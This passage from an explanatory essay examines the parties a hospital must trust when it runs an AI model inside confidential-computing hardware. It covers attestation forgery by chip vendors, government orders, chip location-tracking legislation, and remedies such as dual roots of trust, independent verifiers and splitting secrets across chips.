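| Chip designer | Leave a flaw or hidden function that opens protected memory | Researchers might, often years later, but they would struggle to tell a planted flaw from an honest one |
| Factory and its suppliers | Copy the secrets that go into each chip, or alter the circuit | Almost certainly not |
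| Firmware signer | Sign firmware that leaks data or writes false reports | Possibly, if somebody compares the firmware with what other customers receive |
| Certificate authority | Certify a key that belongs to no real chip | Only if somebody checks the chip against a separate list |
| Verification service | Approve a machine that should have failed | Yes, if the hospital keeps the original reports and has somebody else recheck them |
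| Software author | Log the records, or leave a bug that lets an intruder in | Yes, if competent people read the exact release |
| Whoever guards the building | Let somebody attach a memory interposer | A colleague or a camera might, but the attestation report wouldn't show it |

Fewer than seven companies do these seven jobs. Intel designs its processors, signs their firmware and certifies their keys. It also checks the reports if the hospital uses Intel's verification service.

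The software author is the easiest party to check, because the attestation report identifies the program and outsiders can read the code if the developer publishes it. Firmware is harder to check. When the security company CENSUS examined Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the attestation report included a measurement of the virtual firmware, but the firmware's source code wasn't available. A customer could tell whether the firmware had changed, but not what it did. Malicious firmware in the component that writes the report could also misstate its own version.

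A chip vendor's honest mistakes can do as much harm as dishonesty. In February 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors checked microcode signatures with an insecure hash (CVE-2024-56161). The flaw meant that an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

Buyers of security products often look for a Common Criteria evaluation, in which a laboratory tests a product against a standard set of requirements. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that none of the Intel, AMD or Arm platforms for confidential computing had been through one. Nobody had written such requirements for a TEE with remote attestation. Customers therefore have to rely on the vendors' documentation and on whatever independent researchers find.

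### Vouching for a machine that doesn't exist

A chip vendor's greatest power is its ability to certify keys. Suppose somebody who controls Intel's certificate authority wants to invent a TDX machine. Leaving out the intermediate keys, the forgery would go like this:

1. The forger generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop.
2. The certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine processor with current firmware.
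3. The laptop writes an attestation report with the developer's approved measurement, the hospital's nonce and a hash of the laptop's own connection key, then signs it.
4. The hospital's verifier follows the signatures to Intel's root certificate and accepts the report.

A key stolen from a real chip, as in TEE.fail, comes with that chip's identifier, so Intel can revoke it. A dishonest vendor could forge attestations without a TDX processor and invent a new identifier for each one. The vendor also publishes the revocation list.

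The forger still has to make the hospital connect to the laptop. Intel doesn't carry the hospital's traffic, so Intel would need help from the operator, the developer or someone who controls the network. ANSSI therefore says the usual promise, that a customer needn't trust the cloud provider, holds only if the provider doesn't collude with the manufacturer.

Something similar has happened on the web, where certificate authorities vouch for websites. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the connections of people in Iran. It was discovered weeks later, when a user's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome and Safari now reject website certificates without proof that they were entered in public logs, so a site's owner can look for certificates it never requested. Standard attestation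 checks include no comparable step for chips.

Checking identifiers against a list of the operator's real machines, of the kind used in proofs of ownership, would reveal an invented identifier unless the operator was colluding. The check might not catch AMD, because according to Sakurai, AMD knows the secret from which each chip computes its signing key and so could imitate a chip on the list.

### The case for moving the trust

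Schneier describes the benefit of TEEs as a separation of roles. One company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data.

On an ordinary server, a bribed administrator can copy the hospital's records without help. In a confidential VM, the same administrator needs an unpatched flaw, access to the hardware or an accomplice at the chip vendor. The accomplice doesn't have the records and probably doesn't know which processor they are on. The vendor also sells to banks, governments and rival cloud companies, so it could lose far more than the records are worth if anyone exposed a single forged certificate.

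A better argument for confidential computing is that the hospital relies on the chip vendor anyway. A processor with a hidden function could leak records from an ordinary cloud server, or from a server in the hospital's own basement. Confidential computing therefore mostly reduces the number of parties the hospital must trust, instead of replacing one with another. It does add some new dependence, because a leaked signing key can harm a hospital only if it relies on attestation.

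The fear of losing customers deters a vendor from misconduct only if somebody is likely to catch it, and the table suggests that this is unlikely for the vendor's own misdeeds. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company had sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments for decades, and its business survived because so few customers found out.

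Customers may also stay after they learn of a failure. Unmitigated Risk argues that each wave of adoption creates dependence, so the technology is hard to replace even once everyone understands its gaps, and that the known problems aren't stopping adoption for AI. A service that needs confidential GPUs has few alternatives to NVIDIA. Commercial pressure probably pushes vendors to fix published flaws more than it pushes them to be honest about hidden ones.

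### One failure, every customer

The main argument against trusting a chip vendor instead of the operators is the scale of a single failure. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are spread evenly over 100 operators, and each operator has a 1% chance per year of betraying its customers. On average, ten hospitals a year have their records exposed. If all the hospitals instead depend on one chip vendor, with a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that exposes everyone, the average falls to one hospital a year. Each hospital is ten times safer, but when a failure does happen, it exposes all 1,000 at once.

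The numbers are invented, and a real failure would expose only the hospitals whose machines or traffic an attacker could reach. Still, the example shows why a hospital concerned with its own risk could reasonably disagree with a health ministry, which must also worry about every hospital failing on the same day.

On March 31, 2026, Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted the SGX Global Wrapping Key from Intel's Gemini Lake chips. According to Unmitigated Risk, this key protects another key held in the chip's fuses, so extracting it compromises all the keys derived from those fuses for that generation. No update can change the fuses. But Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer chip, and nobody has demonstrated the same attack on current server processors.

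The vendor also decides when to declare its own product unsafe. Unmitigated Risk cites the 2022 research project SGX.Fail, which found vulnerable machines that still passed attestation months after the flaws became public. A vendor that marks millions of processors as out of date will anger the operators who bought them, so it has a reason to wait.

Customers also can't inspect what they rely on. Much of the firmware is closed, especially on NVIDIA's GPUs. Examining the silicon destroys the chip and doesn't prove that the next one off the production line is the same. The companies that hold the root keys for TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPUs are all American, so one country's courts and agencies have power over all of them.

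### Compared with what?

Whether the shift is an improvement depends on what the hospital would otherwise do.

A hospital that would otherwise use the same operator without protection is better off with confidential computing. It already depended on the processor, and a dishonest administrator now has to work much harder to read its records. If the new weaknesses are exploited, for example by forging attestation reports, the hospital is mostly back where it started, with somebody else able to read its records. It can end up worse off if it trusts the promised protection and therefore sends more sensitive data or picks a less reputable operator.

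If the hospital could run the model on its own guarded server, renting a confidential VM would probably be worse. ANSSI judges that flaws and known attacks make confidential computing generally less secure than a local setup. But the developer in this example won't hand over its weights, so a local server may not be an option.

Confidential computing offers little protection against a government that can give orders to both the operator and the chip vendor. ANSSI puts the manufacturer and attackers with great power to coerce suppliers in the same class, outside the threat model.

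### When the operator and the vendor aren't strangers

The case for shifting trust from the operator to the chip vendor assumes that an attacker needs two separate companies to fail, but sometimes one company fills both roles. Amazon designs Nitro Enclaves and runs the cloud that hosts them, so a hospital that fears Amazon would have to rely on Amazon to certify that it can't see the hospital's records. Nitro may well be better engineering than a processor feature adapted from desktop PCs. Unmitigated Risk praises it as a design built for the cloud, with dedicated resources for each enclave and one clean measurement.

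Google's TPUs raise the same question, since Google designs the chips and runs the service on them. Even where the chip vendor and the cloud company are separate, they work closely together. Cloud companies are among the chip vendors' largest customers, review their designs and learn of flaws before the public does. This closeness makes accidental failures less likely, since the reviews have caught serious bugs, but it also means that the people who could arrange a deliberate failure already know each other.

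Operators also sell "confidential services", such as databases, that they run inside their own TEEs. ANSSI warns that customers can never meaningfully attest such a service, because the provider controls it and shares it among users, and advises treating it with as much caution as the ordinary version. If the hospital's confidential VM sends records to the operator's database, the hospital must trust the operator again, whatever the VM's attestation report contains.

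### Orders from a government

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. An operator that can't read the hospital's records has less to hand over. The authorities could instead try to make the chip vendor sign false firmware or a false certificate. The law on this is unsettled. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so no higher court decided the question.

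France addresses this risk through rules on who owns the operator. SecNumCloud is ANSSI's certification scheme for trusted cloud providers. According to the French provider Cloud Temple, article 19.6 of the scheme aims to shield European data from American secret services, and companies with their head office outside the EU can't qualify. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, says the scheme also limits foreign shareholdings and requires EU-based support staff, and calls it one of Europe's most protectionist digital rules. ANSSI states in its paper that confidential computing isn't enough on its own to meet article 19.6.

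That seems right, because memory encryption doesn't change which courts can give orders to a company. But an ownership rule for operators has a gap too, since a certified French operator still needs server processors and usually buys them from Intel or AMD. The two approaches work better together. If the hospital uses a European operator and American chips, a forger needs a signature from the chip maker and a diverted connection from the operator, and the two companies are under different legal systems, whereas with an American operator one government could order both.

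Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes a more pragmatic approach. Its president, Claudia Plattner, expects Germany to depend on foreign cloud and AI technology for years, according to Particle.news' *BSI Declares Germany’s Digital Sovereignty Unattainable, Urges Technical Controls*, and the agency calls for technical safeguards in the meantime. The BSI has agreed to work with Google Cloud on secure services for German authorities, which the Gesellschaft für Informatik, a German computing society, criticised because of the CLOUD Act. In heise online's *Digital dependency*, Plattner responds to the charge that such agreements deepen the dependence by arguing that the BSI learns from them how the large providers' products work, so that it can prepare realistic plans for leaving them.

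Confidential computing reduces dependence on the operator, and the German internet industry association eco presents it as one way to greater digital sovereignty. However, it also makes customers depend more on chips, and the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, published by Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), lists semiconductors among Europe's critical dependencies.

### Beijing's questions to NVIDIA

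On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, but it published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. The following week its chief security officer argued against adding backdoors or kill switches, saying hackers would exploit them.

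The denial may well be true, but no customer, however powerful, has a practical way to confirm it. China also has an interest in promoting its own chips, so its accusation alone is weak evidence.

### Location checks in exported chips

American lawmakers have moved closer to requiring the tracking that Beijing complained about. The US House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. It originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in chips for export. A July revision, the US House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which seems to leave more room for methods outside the chip.

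*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the draft allowed three methods: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The industry association that NVIDIA belongs to had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this.

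On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the measure. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would require businesses to track their chips (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress was expected to pass it within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). As of December 9, the House had not voted.

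Since November 30, NVIDIA has, on its own initiative, required emerging cloud companies outside the United States to run its location-checking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications.

The time a chip takes to reply puts an upper limit on its distance, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may have been busy. The chip also has to sign the reply, or a nearby computer could answer for it. The location check therefore relies on the same sort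 of key as attestation, and someone who stole the key could defeat both.

A location check would fill a gap in the hospital's attestation report but add another component that has to work correctly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the required mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. The version of the bill it analysed would also require the Commerce Department to study whether chips need further functions, such as checks on their workload, reduced performance or a kill switch.

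A kill switch would threaten the hospital's service but not the secrecy of its records. A workload check is more worrying, because a confidential GPU is meant to keep outsiders from learning what it computes. Designers could perhaps limit the check to a few harmless facts, such as the total amount of computation. But customers would again have to take the vendor's word that the check revealed nothing else, and foreign customers would know that the vendor's government had asked for it.

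### Two vendors' roots at once

One remedy is to accept a machine only if two vendors vouch for it. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 2% chance of being able to forge vendor A's evidence and a 3% chance for vendor B's. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

or 0.06%, about one in 1,700. Now add a 1% chance of an event that defeats both vendors together, such as a secret order from a government with power over both. The total becomes

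0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.0106

or about 1.06%, almost 18 times as high. The shared cause now accounts for nearly all the risk, and adding a third vendor exposed to the same cause would hardly help.

Apple requires two independent roots of trust for sensitive components when Private Cloud Compute runs on Google's machines, but its announcement doesn't specify which roots it pairs. If Google's Titan chip is one of them, it would help protect against an outsider with a stolen Intel key. But Google could presumably produce any evidence it wanted from Titan, so the customer would still depend on Intel alone for protection against a dishonest operator. Apple's control of the software and its ledger of hardware make such a fraud harder to hide, but they don't make Titan independent of Google.

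Two roots also protect only against false evidence. They don't help if one of the chips leaks, because the hospital's records are unencrypted inside both the processor and the GPU. If each has an independent 2% or 3% chance of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494

or about 5%, higher than for either chip alone. Running the whole service on two makes of processor and comparing the answers would have the same drawback. It would catch a chip that computed a wrong answer, but it would give the records a second place to leak from. Blockchains show this trade-off in an extreme form. Allen and colleagues explain that they ensure correct execution by having many computers agree on the result, but don't by themselves keep anything secret.

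### Open designs

A second remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, is an open design for a separate security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022. It is a block of circuitry that a chipmaker builds into a larger processor, where it measures the first firmware to run and holds the chip's identity.

Anyone can read these designs, look for flaws and test them in simulation. This mainly helps with the chip designer's row in the table, and more with accidental flaws than planted ones. Competing companies that share one design can also pool their reviewers. But a flaw they all miss would appear in all their chips, so if Caliptra were widely adopted, two vendors would be less independent than they seem.

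Caliptra also covers only a small part of the processor's security. It can establish which firmware a processor started, but it doesn't encrypt main memory or enforce the boundary around a confidential VM. Most of the software attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted those two functions. An open design also doesn't remove the need to trust the factory.

Above all, even with an open design, someone still has to sign a certificate stating that a given key belongs to a genuine chip, and the signer could lie by certifying a key for a chip that doesn't exist. Public logs of these certificates would address that problem more directly than an open design, and vendors could introduce them without changing their chips.

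### Verifiers and key holders outside the vendor

A vendor's own verification service, such as Intel Trust Authority, frees the hospital from the operator's word but deepens its reliance on the vendor.

A verifier independent of both the chip vendor and the operator could enforce stricter firmware rules than the vendor's, keep old reports for later investigation, and compare the evidence that different customers receive. It could raise an alarm if one chip's identifier appeared in Frankfurt and Singapore on the same afternoon. But it can't distinguish a false certificate from a true one, since both lead to the vendor's root.

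Few organisations are ready to run such checks themselves. Unmitigated Risk cites a December 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents called validating attestation their top challenge. Firmware and operating-system makers could help by publishing signed reference values for every release, but few vendors use the formats that exist for this.

ANSSI recommends a similar separation for keys. If the customer can't trust the operator, the service that releases decryption keys should belong to another company or to the customer. Supplying a key to the operator's own key service, often sold as "bring your own key", doesn't solve the problem, because the customer must still trust the operator to use it properly.

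Relying on a separate key holder makes the service less available, because it stops if the operator, the key holder or the link between them fails. If each works 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, all three work together about 99.7% of the time, which means roughly 26 hours of interruption a year instead of nine for the operator alone. This may be acceptable for a hospital that uses the model to summarise routine notes, but less so for one that uses it in an emergency department.

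### Splitting secrets among different makes of chip

The last remedy avoids storing a whole secret in any one make of chip. Signal does this for its users' recovery secrets. Suppose a developer splits a weight key into three shares, held in Intel, AMD and Amazon TEEs, so that any two shares recover it. If an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking each one and the failures are independent, the chance of breaking at least two is

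3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single TEE. The developer can also lose one share without losing the key. The shares should be in different companies' data centres, because one operator with a technician and a few interposers could otherwise attack several makes of chip in the same building.

This works well for a secret that a service stores for months and needs only briefly. It works less well for the hospital's records, because a language model can't summarise half a record in one TEE and half in another. Secure multi-party computation would avoid this problem, but it is still too slow for long documents on large models, so the hospital remains exposed to a failure in either the processor or the GPU.
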